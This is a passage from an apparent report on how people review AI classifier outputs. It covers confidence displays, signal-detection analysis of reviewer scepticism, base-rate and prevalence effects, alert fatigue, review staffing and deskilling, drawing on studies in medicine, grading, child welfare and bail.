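Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American AI users a chatbot's answer to a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Depending on the group, the answer came with a "high" or "low" confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), links to sources, links with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt, or nothing. People trusted answers with percentages least and answers with labels most, but the difference was small. Across the formats that conveyed confidence, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out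 of 5 and low-confidence ones at 3.62. The study measured impressions, so it can't show which format helps people catch errors.

The researchers also interviewed eight users, who disagreed about what a confidence percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was right. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer, which would be a reason not to check it again. A display can avoid this confusion by stating the count behind the number, such as "of 100 local scans with this score, 52 showed a tumour". Just renaming the score probably won't help, since doing so made almost no difference to accuracy or over-reliance in *Believing without Seeing* (2025).

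Some experiments support showing reviewers the model's confidence as a number. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that people relied on an AI more appropriately when they saw its confidence levels. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, showing exact scores and showing three score levels both helped people who reviewed every statement. But *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores did not improve decisions, because people struggled with the same cases as the AI.

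The evidence for verbal warnings is worse. The same paper cites research in which hedging made people accept fewer answers without making them more accurate. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a 400-person experiment in which a standing disclaimer and highlighting uncertain words could both reduce over-reliance, but generally didn't help people tell good advice from bad. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty word by word even made people agree with the AI more often.

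Coloured bands are easy to read, but they can make a classifier's results look more certain than they are. *Evaluating spoken language as a biomarker for automated screening of cognitive impairment* describes a dementia classifier with a green band up to 45% risk, amber up to 65% and red above that. Excluding the amber cases, it was 84% accurate, but its sensitivity was only 68%, so about a third of the people with dementia outside the amber band were in the green one, which a busy clinician could easily read as "healthy".

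The cut-offs should fall where the right action changes. In the earlier example where a miss was ten times as bad as a false alarm and reviewers' time had a small cost, green would end at 0.016 and red would start at 0.45. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) similarly recommends expressing confidence as a suggested action where possible.

| Display | Where it fits best | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
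| Calibrated number | Reviewers who will combine it with their own judgement | They misread it or give it the wrong weight |
| Three coloured bands | Each band has its own action | Green looks safe, and nearly identical cases can get different colours |
| Words | Explaining a specific doubt, such as a blurred image | General wariness, even of correct outputs |
| No display | The scores aren't calibrated locally, or the confident cases are already automated | Reviewers can't tell which outputs need more time |

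### Confident and uncertain errors

A confident error is more dangerous than an uncertain one when the score determines how much checking a case gets. If the organisation automates confident cases, nobody will see the error. If a person reviews it, they may put in less effort, as the fact-checkers did. They may also feel surer of the result, as in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), where people were more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high.

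More errors can still get through review among low-confidence outputs, because more of those outputs are wrong. Suppose 1,000 outputs have a calibrated score of 0.95, so 50 are wrong. If reviewers accept 80% of those errors, 40 get through. Of another 1,000 outputs scored 0.60, 400 are wrong, so 120 errors get through even if reviewers accept only 30% of them.

A low-confidence label doesn't guarantee that reviewers will be careful. In Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues' study, eight pathologists made 312 AI-assisted readings of slides that showed invasive cancer, and missed it 35 times. The AI was also wrong in 19 of those 35 readings, which came from six slides that it had marked as low confidence. The less experienced pathologists sometimes followed the AI to a diagnosis of "healthy" or "low-grade". The AI still helped overall, raising sensitivity for cancer from 83% to 89%, but automatically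 sending low-confidence slides to a second pathologist would probably have helped more than only marking them.

### Marking unfamiliar inputs

The six slides had crushed tissue, badly angled cuts or cancer hidden beneath a normal surface. This AI was unsure about them, but a classifier can be very confident about an input unlike anything in its training data. If its probabilities for four grades must add up to 100%, it will grade even a photograph of a shoe, possibly with a high score. Checking calibration on ordinary cases won't reveal this problem, so unfamiliar inputs need a separate check.

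The simplest check compares each case with a list of the conditions the classifier was built for, such as scanner model, image type, language and patient age. A second check compares the classifier's internal numerical descriptions of the input and the training examples to measure how far apart they are. The organisation could mark any case further away than 99% of its ordinary cases, which would mark about 100 of every 10,000 ordinary cases.

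For a marked case, the screen should replace the score with the reason for the mark, such as "scanner not in training data". The organisation should then handle the case through whatever process it would use without a classifier, as in MASAI. Before relying on the check that marks cases, the organisation should test it with unusual ones. The check will still miss some, because a slide with cancer under a normal surface may look ordinary to the software.

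## When scepticism helps review and when it harms it

Reviewers often hear that they should be sceptical of the classifier. They can respond by getting better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones, which always helps. They can also reject more outputs overall, which catches more errors but also rejects more correct outputs. Whether rejecting more outputs helps depends mostly on how often the classifier is wrong.

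### Discrimination and criterion

Signal detection theory measures these two kinds of scepticism separately. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) uses it to design tests of how well people check an AI's work.

Here the signal is a wrong output. Each output looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer, who overrides it if it looks suspicious enough. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but some look fine, and some right outputs look odd. Discrimination, *d′*, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer overrides, measured from the midpoint between the averages. If *H* is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches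 and *F* is the share of right outputs that they override:

$$d'=z(H)-z(F)\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H)+z(F)]$$

The function *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. When *c* is zero, the reviewer misses errors and overturns correct outputs at the same rate. The higher *c* is, the more the reviewer leans towards accepting outputs.

Suppose a trusting reviewer catches 40% of errors and wrongly changes 2% of correct outputs, while a sceptical one catches 70% and wrongly changes 10%. The two tell errors from correct outputs about equally well, with a *d′* of 1.80 for the trusting reviewer and 1.81 for the sceptic. They differ in their criterion, which is 1.15 for the trusting reviewer and 0.38 for the sceptic, who is readier to call any output wrong. A reviewer who caught 70% of errors and wrongly changed only 2% of correct outputs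 would have a *d′* of 2.58.

The table shows the mistakes left in 1,000 outputs after each of them has finished:

| Reviewer | 10% of outputs wrong: errors missed + right outputs spoiled | 40% of outputs wrong: errors missed + right outputs spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 + 0 = 100 | 400 + 0 = 400 |
| Trusting | 60 + 18 = 78 | 240 + 12 = 252 |
| Sceptical | 30 + 90 = 120 | 120 + 60 = 180 |
| Discerning | 30 + 18 = 48 | 120 + 12 = 132 |

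When 10% of outputs are wrong, the sceptic leaves more mistakes than if nobody had reviewed them at all. To find the break-even point, let *w* be the share of outputs that are wrong. The sceptic catches an extra 30% of the wrong outputs and spoils an extra 8% of the right ones, so scepticism pays when:

$$0.30\,w>0.08\,(1-w)\quad\Rightarrow\quad w>\frac{0.08}{0.38}\approx 21\%$$

When the classifier's error rate is below about 5%, even the trusting reviewer introduces more errors than they correct. These figures assume that rejecting a wrong output produces the right answer, which is true only when there are two categories. With more categories, the reviewer also has to pick the right one, so the break-even error rate is higher.

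#### Unequal costs and different kinds of output

If the two mistakes aren't equally bad, the rule becomes:

$$\frac{w}{1-w}>\frac{\text{extra share of right outputs spoiled}}{\text{extra share of errors caught}}\times\frac{\text{cost of a spoiled right output}}{\text{cost of an accepted error}}$$

When an accepted error is ten times as bad as a spoiled right output, the break-even point falls from 21% to 2.6%.

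The share of wrong outputs can also differ greatly between flagged and unflagged cases. In the screening clinic described earlier, 495 of the 585 flags are wrong, or 85%. Compared with the trusting reviewer, the sceptic would remove about 149 more false flags and dismiss seven more real tumours. The classifier is wrong about only ten of the 9,415 unflagged scans, and the sceptic would raise about 750 extra false alarms there to find three more tumours. Many clinics would want the same reviewer to be sceptical of flags and trusting of unflagged scans, a distinction that the instruction "be sceptical of the AI" leaves out.

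For equal costs, the criterion that leaves the fewest mistakes is:

$$c=\frac{1}{d'}\ln\frac{1-w}{w}$$

With a *d′* of 1.8, the decision criterion that minimises mistakes is 1.22 when 10% of outputs are wrong and 0.23 when 40% are. The trusting reviewer's criterion is already close to the first figure, and the sceptic's is fairly close to the second. At those respective error rates, a change of attitude could save each reviewer only a mistake or two per 1,000 outputs. They would need more skill or better evidence to do much better.

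Seeing a classifier's output can change a reviewer's criterion, which is how much evidence they require. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that an AI's recommendation has this effect on analysts even when overall performance stays the same. Systems that help people examine a hypothesis without recommending an answer leave the criterion close to where it would be without AI. In the face-matching experiment by Howard and colleagues, the labels also changed the criterion but not people's ability to tell matching faces from non-matching ones.

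### Sceptics in the greenhouse-gas experiment

In an experiment on company emissions reports, Beck and colleagues tested whether sceptics make better reviewers. A week before the task, they asked people six questions about AI and automation. The more sceptical respondents accepted fewer wrong values and were more accurate overall, although they also overrode more right values.

The mix of cases favoured sceptics. Each of the 2,784 participants checked ten values, but the researchers scored only the last seven because the first three were part of an experimental treatment. Four of the seven were wrong, so rejecting everything would have scored 57% and accepting everything 43%. With that mix, a sceptic who overrides an extra 1% of the correct values is still more accurate overall if they catch more than an extra 0.75% of the wrong ones. If only 10% of the values had been wrong, the sceptic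 would have had to catch more than an extra 9%.

So the result doesn't show that sceptics were better at telling right values from wrong ones. The abstract's claim that they "detected errors more reliably" is true of the wrong values but omits the right ones they rejected. The researchers also had attitude scores for only 1,230 participants. The rest, recruited without the survey, performed much like the more AI-friendly half of those surveyed, so an organisation that hires online reviewers without asking about their attitudes may get mostly trusting ones.

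#### Required corrections

Half the participants had to type the correct value whenever they rejected a suggested one. According to the abstract of the 2026 journal version by Beck and colleagues, people made fewer corrections and more often accepted wrong suggestions under this requirement. The original abstract also said that it "reduced human engagement", a phrase the journal abstract drops.

Accuracy didn't fall, though this is missing from both abstracts. It was 68% when people had to type a value and 66% when they didn't, and there was no difference in a regression that adjusted for other factors. People who had to type a value accepted more errors (undercorrection) but made fewer correct values wrong (overcorrection). Because four of the seven values were wrong, accuracy could hold steady only if overcorrection fell by more percentage points than undercorrection rose. With a classifier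 that is usually right, the same change in behaviour would probably have improved accuracy.

Requiring reviewers to correct the outputs they reject is still a poor choice where accepting a wrong output is much worse than changing a correct one to a wrong one. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of people judge the outputs and another supply the corrections, so that rejecting an output takes no more work than accepting it.

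#### First impressions, bonuses and time

Whether the first three values were all right or all wrong made no meaningful difference to how people handled the other seven. This result differs from the forecasting studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people saw a model's forecasts next to the true results and became less willing to use the model after seeing it err. The emissions paper describes no such feedback, so participants who missed the early errors had nothing to react to.

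A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10%, on top of £1.95 for the task, didn't improve accuracy either. It may have been too small or too hard to win. People may also have lacked knowledge rather than effort. One table showed a correct value that people could recognise as correct only if they knew the two ways companies count emissions from purchased electricity, and just 21% got it right.

The time people spent was an unreliable guide to the quality of their review. They spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 on each of the rest, and they spent no longer on wrong values than on right ones. On its own, total time had almost no correlation with accuracy. In the regression, slower people were more accurate, but they also rejected more right values. Like the sceptics, they benefited because most of the values in the test were wrong.

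### Teachers who distrusted the AI but accepted its grades

General attitudes towards AI may predict who overrides it more, but they don't guarantee that a person will correct a particular error. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise in their own subject and a checklist showing which of its five answers were correct. Each exercise came with a grade of 5 out of 10, attributed to either a colleague or an AI, and the teachers then gave their own grade.

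The grade of 5 was always three points off. In the harsh version the student had four correct answers and deserved 8, and in the lenient version the student had one and deserved 2.

| Planted grade | Distance from fair grade, "colleague" | Distance from fair grade, "AI" | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh: 5 instead of 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
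| Lenient: 5 instead of 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Teachers removed about half of the harsh error under either label, but a little less when they thought the grade came from an AI. The adjusted difference is 22% of the gap under the colleague's label. For lenient grades, the label made no clear difference. Teachers corrected these poorly whether they thought the grades came from an AI or a colleague, leaving larger errors than they did for harsh grades.

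Afterwards, the same teachers said they were mildly unwilling to let AI grade, averaging −1.03 on a scale from −5 to 5. They also rated the AI grader less favourably than the human one. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that "distrust didn't make them more vigilant". This is compatible with the emissions experiment, because Beck and colleagues compared sceptical people with trusting ones, while Goulas and colleagues compared an AI label with a human one. Sceptics could make more corrections than their colleagues even if the average teacher still defers to a harsh AI grader.

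The paper's explanation is less convincing than its main result. The paper attributes over half of the effect to teachers seeing the harsh AI as able and responsible. But teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions, with a smaller gap in the harsh one. They gave these ratings after grading, so they may partly have been justifying what they had just done.

The AI label most clearly affected teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* presents younger, more educated and technologically confident teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. Goulas and colleagues are more cautious because some of the group estimates overlap.

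Since every planted grade was wrong, the experiment can't distinguish teachers who recognised the error from teachers who would change any grade. The checklist also made the right answer unusually easy to work out. Ordinary grading would be harder, and the researchers say this could lead teachers to rely more on either the AI or their own judgement.

### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

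Megalokonomou also told Monash University that "it's not enough to just tell people AI can be wrong". *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested almost exactly that. In three experiments, people sorted images of made-up tissue samples as positive or negative according to whether dark or light cells were more common. Each of the first 60 images came with an AI's label, which was wrong for ten of them, all samples with the same 60–40 split between the two colours.

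| Experiment | Warning | Wrong labels followed, with warning | Wrong labels followed, without warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 175 students | "20% of the recommendations … are wrong" | 13% | 29% |
| 1: same students | "80% of the recommendations … are correct" | 20% | 29% |
| 2: 198 online participants | AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | 30% |
| 3: 243 online participants | Same as in experiment 2 | 32% | 35% |

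In the first experiment, only the group told about the 20% error rate clearly did better than the group told nothing, and only in the second half of the assisted images. The difference between stating an error rate and stating an accuracy rate could easily be due to chance, so the advice to state the error rate is reasonable but supported by little evidence. The general warning worked in the second experiment. The third experiment repeated the second and added a group that had no AI. This time, the warning made no significant difference while the AI was giving advice.

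Where the warnings worked, people still accepted nearly all the correct labels. This would be expected if the warnings helped people tell correct labels from wrong ones, but the task was very easy. In the third experiment, people working without the AI made mistakes on only 4% of the samples that the AI got wrong. A warned person who looked again could usually see the answer, and had little reason to reject a correct label. On the harder task of matching masked faces, telling people the algorithm's accuracy did not improve their judgements.

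People followed the AI even though most of them knew it made mistakes. In the third experiment, more than 80% of those with AI advice said they had noticed errors, and they put the error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. They still followed about a third of the wrong labels. In the first experiment, the group that received no accuracy information estimated the error rate most accurately but also followed the most wrong labels.

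A reviewer who knows how often a classifier is wrong still doesn't know which outputs to doubt. In Vicente and Matute's study, all the AI's errors were on one kind of sample, so a warning that named that kind might have worked better. They did not test such a warning, but an organisation that has analysed its classifier's errors could easily do so.

Some people kept making the AI's mistake after the researchers switched it off. In the third experiment, the error rate on those samples was 24% for people who hadn't been warned, 15% for those who had, and 6% for those who had never had the AI. Only the unwarned group did clearly worse than the people without AI. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning protected people, but the two groups that had used the AI didn't differ significantly from each other. The second experiment is better evidence that the warning helped.

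### Tutors who overrode correct advice

Experienced people may be sceptical because they can judge the case themselves or because they overestimate their ability to do so. In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 47 trained tutors and 48 other people judged whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective. GPT-4 supplied a label, and the researchers chose cases so that 80% of its labels were right.

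| | Tutors | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy with AI's label | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Wrong labels rejected | 34.0% | 24.5% |
| Right labels rejected | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Discrimination, *d′* | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Criterion, *c* | 0.62 | 0.90 |

The last two rows, calculated here from the group averages, show that tutors and non-tutors were equally poor at telling right labels from wrong ones, but the tutors rejected more of both. Their extra scepticism would have improved accuracy only if more than about 43% of the labels had been wrong, but only 20% were. The tutors rejected more than two right labels for every wrong one, and they would have scored 80% by accepting every label.

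The results for these tutors don't show that expertise makes people worse reviewers. Without the AI, they were no more accurate than the others, so they had confidence or caution without any measurable advantage at this task. They were also much younger, averaging 22 years old compared with 39, so something other than training may explain the difference. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions far better than inexperienced ones and did just as well when the suggestions were right.

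Written reasons from GPT-4 made people accept more labels, both right and wrong, and didn't significantly improve accuracy. Highlighting the relevant words had no clear effect on how often people accepted right or wrong labels. Both kinds of explanation slowed people down, from about 6 seconds per case with the label alone to between 10 and 13.

### Overrides that fall unequally

A reviewer may also be sceptical about some people's cases and not others'. Child welfare offers some of the more encouraging evidence that reviewers can direct their scepticism at a tool's errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool gives a risk score to each report of suspected abuse or neglect, and a worker decides whether to open an investigation. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores incorrect. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that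 workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was incorrect, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. This selective scepticism was possible because the workers had information besides the score.

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) studied the same county in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. They calculated that following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which Black and white children's cases were investigated. With the workers' decisions, the gap was 9%. This shows that human discretion need not widen a disparity, though it doesn't prove that the workers' decisions were more accurate.

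Reviewers can be more sceptical of a risk score for one group than for another, as bail decisions in Kentucky show. The state required judges to consider a risk score and made release without a money bond the default for defendants at low or moderate risk. Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, found that judges were more likely to override this default for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants.

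Unequal overrides could still be correct if judges knew something that the score left out. This is hard to check because nobody can observe whether a detained person would have committed a crime if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed a way to estimate how well judges' overrides perform despite this gap. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those judges did no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

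An average can hide this kind of selective scepticism. Suppose a tool recommends release for 1,000 people in each of two groups, and 100 of the recommendations in each group are wrong. A judge catches 40 of the errors in each group, but overrides 2% of the right recommendations in the first group and 10% in the second. Across both groups, the judge overrides 6% of the right recommendations. But 18 people in the first group are wrongly denied release, compared with 90 in the second, even though the judge catches the same number of errors in each. An organisation can see this difference only if it calculates the share of errors caught and the share of right recommendations overridden separately for each group.

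### Why some studies find over-reliance and others find neglect

Part of the disagreement arises because studies can detect different mistakes. If every planted output is wrong, as in the grading experiment, a study can only find undercorrection. A study that includes right outputs can also find overcorrection, and often finds both. The tutors accepted 66% of wrong labels and rejected 21% of right ones. Both mistakes came from difficulty telling right labels from wrong ones, although the first looks like blind trust and the second like stubbornness. Making the tutors more or less willing to reject labels would only have exchanged one kind of mistake for the other.

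People who see the output before judging a case themselves may never form a separate view, while people who have already committed to an answer tend to defend it. Berger and colleagues analysed ten datasets and found that people usually kept their first answer when the AI disagreed. Using signal detection theory, they concluded that people were bad at telling right advice from wrong and too reluctant to take advice.

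People who always switched to the AI's answer in those disagreements would have been right about 62% of the time, while people who chose for themselves were right only about 52% of the time. But the best remedy varied between datasets. On hotel reviews, where the AI was far more accurate than people, taking more advice would have helped a lot. On book reviews, people were 88% accurate and the AI 84%, and people's criterion was already close to neutral. Only a large improvement in discrimination would have made taking advice as accurate as combining separate judgements. Less accurate people were no more willing to take advice than accurate ones, so they didn't seem to adjust for their own weakness.

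Studies also differ in what they count as the right amount of trust. Experiments that compare people with an ideal reasoner often find that people give the AI too little weight, as Agarwal and colleagues did with radiologists. In the fact-checking experiment, people underused the AI mainly because they were overconfident in their own evidence. Such reviewers need to see their own error rate, so telling them how accurate the classifier is won't solve the problem.

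The same person can show both tendencies on different cases. The fact-checkers in Agarwal and colleagues' study put in less effort when the AI was confident but still gave its predictions too little weight overall. If an organisation has evidence of only one of these problems, trying to fix that one could easily make the other worse.

The table shows what to expect from asking reviewers to be more sceptical under different conditions.

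| Condition | Likely effect of more scepticism | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Most outputs of this kind are right, and the two mistakes are equally bad | Harm, unless discrimination also improves | Tutors in Chen and colleagues |
| A large share of outputs of this kind are wrong | Benefit, even if discrimination stays the same | Emissions values in Beck and colleagues |
| An accepted error is much worse than a spoiled right output | Benefit at much lower error rates | Break-even falls from 21% to 2.6% at ten to one |
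| The reviewer can easily see the right answer after a second look | Possible benefit at little cost | First two experiments by Vicente and Matute, but not the third |
| The classifier is much more accurate than the reviewer | Harm | Hotel reviews in Berger and colleagues |
| The reviewer has evidence that the classifier lacks | Benefit if the reviewer uses it to pick out wrong outputs | Child welfare workers who saw incorrect scores |
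| The reviewer doubts some groups' results more than others' | Harm to one group that the average may hide | Kentucky bail decisions |
| The reviewer says they distrust AI | Unpredictable for any particular error | Harsh grades in Goulas and colleagues |

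## Keeping reviewers attentive and competent

A reviewer's criterion can shift even when nobody asks them to be more or less sceptical. People who search for something rare become less willing to report it and miss a larger share of the targets. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect ("prevalence" means the base rate). Reviewers who face mostly false flags may also start dismissing flags out of habit. Those who rely on a classifier for long enough may lose the skill to judge a case without it.

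### The prevalence effect

In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search for targets in simulated baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the scans contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Wolfe and colleagues reasoned that after many scans without a target, people gave up each search sooner.

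Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months, which raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single session, knowing it was a study. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but 12% of the same cancers in the session. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six readers in the session.

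The two readings differed in more than the base rate. A radiologist in a test knows that someone will count the misses and that an unnecessary recall won't harm a patient, and both are reasons to flag more. The false positive rate was higher in the session (27% compared with 20%), though that could be chance. With cancer as the signal, these rates give a criterion of 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the session. Discrimination was also lower in the clinic (1.37 compared with 1.79), so tiredness or interruptions may have contributed, but 50 cancers are too few to be sure.

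*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's decision criterion shifted by 1.8 standard deviations towards answering "absent", but there was no clear effect on their ability to tell targets from non-targets. The shift was no smaller in professionals than in novices. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the true average may be lower.

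In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation, based on an experiment with 60 people. A break may help a reviewer whose attention has drifted, but it won't change the expectations of a reviewer who has learned that targets are rare.

### Why an accurate classifier's errors are hard to find

A good classifier leaves few errors for reviewers to find. In the screening clinic described earlier, tumours appear in 1% of all scans but in only about 0.1% of the unflagged ones. Tumours are therefore about ten times rarer in the unflagged scans than in the scans reviewers checked before the clinic had a classifier.

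Better classifiers are still worth having. If reviewers missed classifier errors at the rates found in the 2005 experiment, reviewing 10,000 outputs would leave 350 errors when half the outputs were wrong and 30 when 1% were wrong. Errors before review would fall fifty-fold, from 5,000 to 100, but errors left after review would fall only about twelvefold.

When errors are rare, missing more of them can also minimise total mistakes. Suppose a reviewer has a discrimination of 1.8, like the trusting and sceptical reviewers in the previous section, and the classifier is wrong 1% of the time. By the formula given there, the criterion that leaves the fewest mistakes catches only about 5% of the errors. If accepting an error is ten times as bad as overriding a right output, the best criterion catches about 35%. Telling reviewers to be vigilant can't remove this trade-off between catching errors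 and overriding right outputs. To catch 90% of the errors, this reviewer would have to override 30% of the right outputs. In 10,000 outputs, that is about 3,000 wrong overrides to catch 90 errors.

Reviewers may also miss rare kinds of errors even when they catch the common ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer's overall catch rate can therefore be high even if the reviewer almost never notices one rare type of error.

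### Alert fatigue

When most flags are false, people may begin to dismiss them without really looking, a problem called alert fatigue. Sánchez describes an independent test of a model that hundreds of US hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Across 38,455 hospital stays, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false, so a doctor who dismissed every alert unread would usually have been right.

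A high override rate doesn't prove that reviewers are tired. In the Scottish breast-screening study by de Vries and colleagues, radiologists dismissed 96% of the AI flags they reviewed, usually quickly. But they had already examined the flagged scans and decided against recall, which gave them a reason to dismiss the flags quickly.

Suppose two doctors each receive 1,000 alerts, of which 120 are real, and each dismisses 900:

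| Doctor | Real alerts dismissed | False alerts dismissed | Override rate | Share of accepted alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismisses by habit | 108 of 120 | 792 of 880 | 90% | 12% |
| Dismisses for good reason | 30 of 120 | 870 of 880 | 90% | 90% |

To tell the two doctors apart, someone who can't see their decisions has to determine which alerts in a random sample of each doctor's dismissals were real cases. In a sample of 100 from each, about 12 of the first doctor's dismissals and about three of the second's would be real cases.

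System logs can give an earlier warning. It is a bad sign if a doctor dismisses alerts without opening the patient's record, or dismisses more of them late in a busy shift even though the alerts are no less accurate then. Quick dismissal alone is weaker evidence, because an experienced doctor can recognise some false alarms at a glance.

### Staffing the review

Reviewers may also dismiss flags quickly because they have no time to do anything else. Suppose the clinic screens its 10,000 scans over a five-day week, which produces 117 flags a day, and two reviewers each have three hours a day to read them:

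$$\text{minutes per flag}=\frac{\text{reviewers}\times\text{minutes each}}{\text{flags per day}}=\frac{2\times180}{117}\approx3.1$$

The clinic then lowers the threshold to catch more tumours. Sensitivity rises from 90% to 95%, but specificity falls from 95% to 85%:

| | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True flags per week | 90 | 95 |
| False flags per week | 495 | 1,485 |
| Flags per day | 117 | 316 |
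| Precision | 15% | 6% |
| Time per flag with two reviewers | 3 min 5 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Reviewers needed for three minutes per flag | 2 | 6 |

At the original threshold, reviewers who keep 90% of true flags find 81 tumours a week. At the lower threshold, they would find 85 or 86 if they were just as accurate in a third of the time. If they rush and keep fewer than about 85% of the true flags, the clinic will find fewer tumours than before.

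The clinic also needs to plan for busier days than average. Even at the original threshold, chance alone would sometimes produce about 138 flags in a day, which is 414 minutes of work at three minutes each, but the two reviewers have only 360. The clinic should decide in advance whether the remaining scans wait until the next day or go to someone else, because otherwise the reviewers will probably hurry.

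### Whether people lose the skill

Even reviewers who have enough time may get worse at judging cases without software's help. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths called polyps in the bowel. Detection software can mark possible polyps on the screen.

Sánchez describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software. The study compared colonoscopies performed without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

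The study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the software, so a seasonal change or an existing trend could explain the drop. The patients may also have differed: if doctors used the software on those who seemed most likely to have adenomas, the other patients would have had fewer to find. The drop remained after a statistical adjustment, but the adjustment could account only for recorded differences.

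Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no lasting loss. Thirteen doctors in Norway performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without detection software, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before | With software | After removal | Odds after removal relative to before, adjusted where needed (95% confidence interval) |
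|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided performance. They suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using the software. Such a recovery would do little to help an organisation that plans to keep its classifier and needs people who can work when it fails.

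The Norwegian results are also less reassuring about experienced doctors than they first appear. The software didn't help those doctors find more polyps, so they may never have depended on it, and the confidence interval includes a fall in their detection rate to about 23%. Among the inexperienced doctors, two years of practice could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

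Training with computer-aided detection software might improve doctors' later unaided work. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with the software later performed better colonoscopies than conventionally trained doctors. But the study included only six doctors, so the difference may reflect who was in each group.

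### Learning from evidence that contradicts the classifier

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians recruited online would notice after enough cases that a classifier was wrong. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of them highly sensitive to a treatment and half less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient recovered.

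| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with treatment / without | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness for "highly sensitive" patients, out of 100 | 70 | 68 |
| Rated effectiveness for "less sensitive" patients | 51 | 47 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

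The physicians' own choices helped make the labels look right. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 14 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients, only because more of the "highly sensitive" group got a treatment that worked. To discover the error, physicians had to compare treated patients across the two labels. In the second experiment, they also had to leave enough patients untreated to see that untreated patients recovered just as often.

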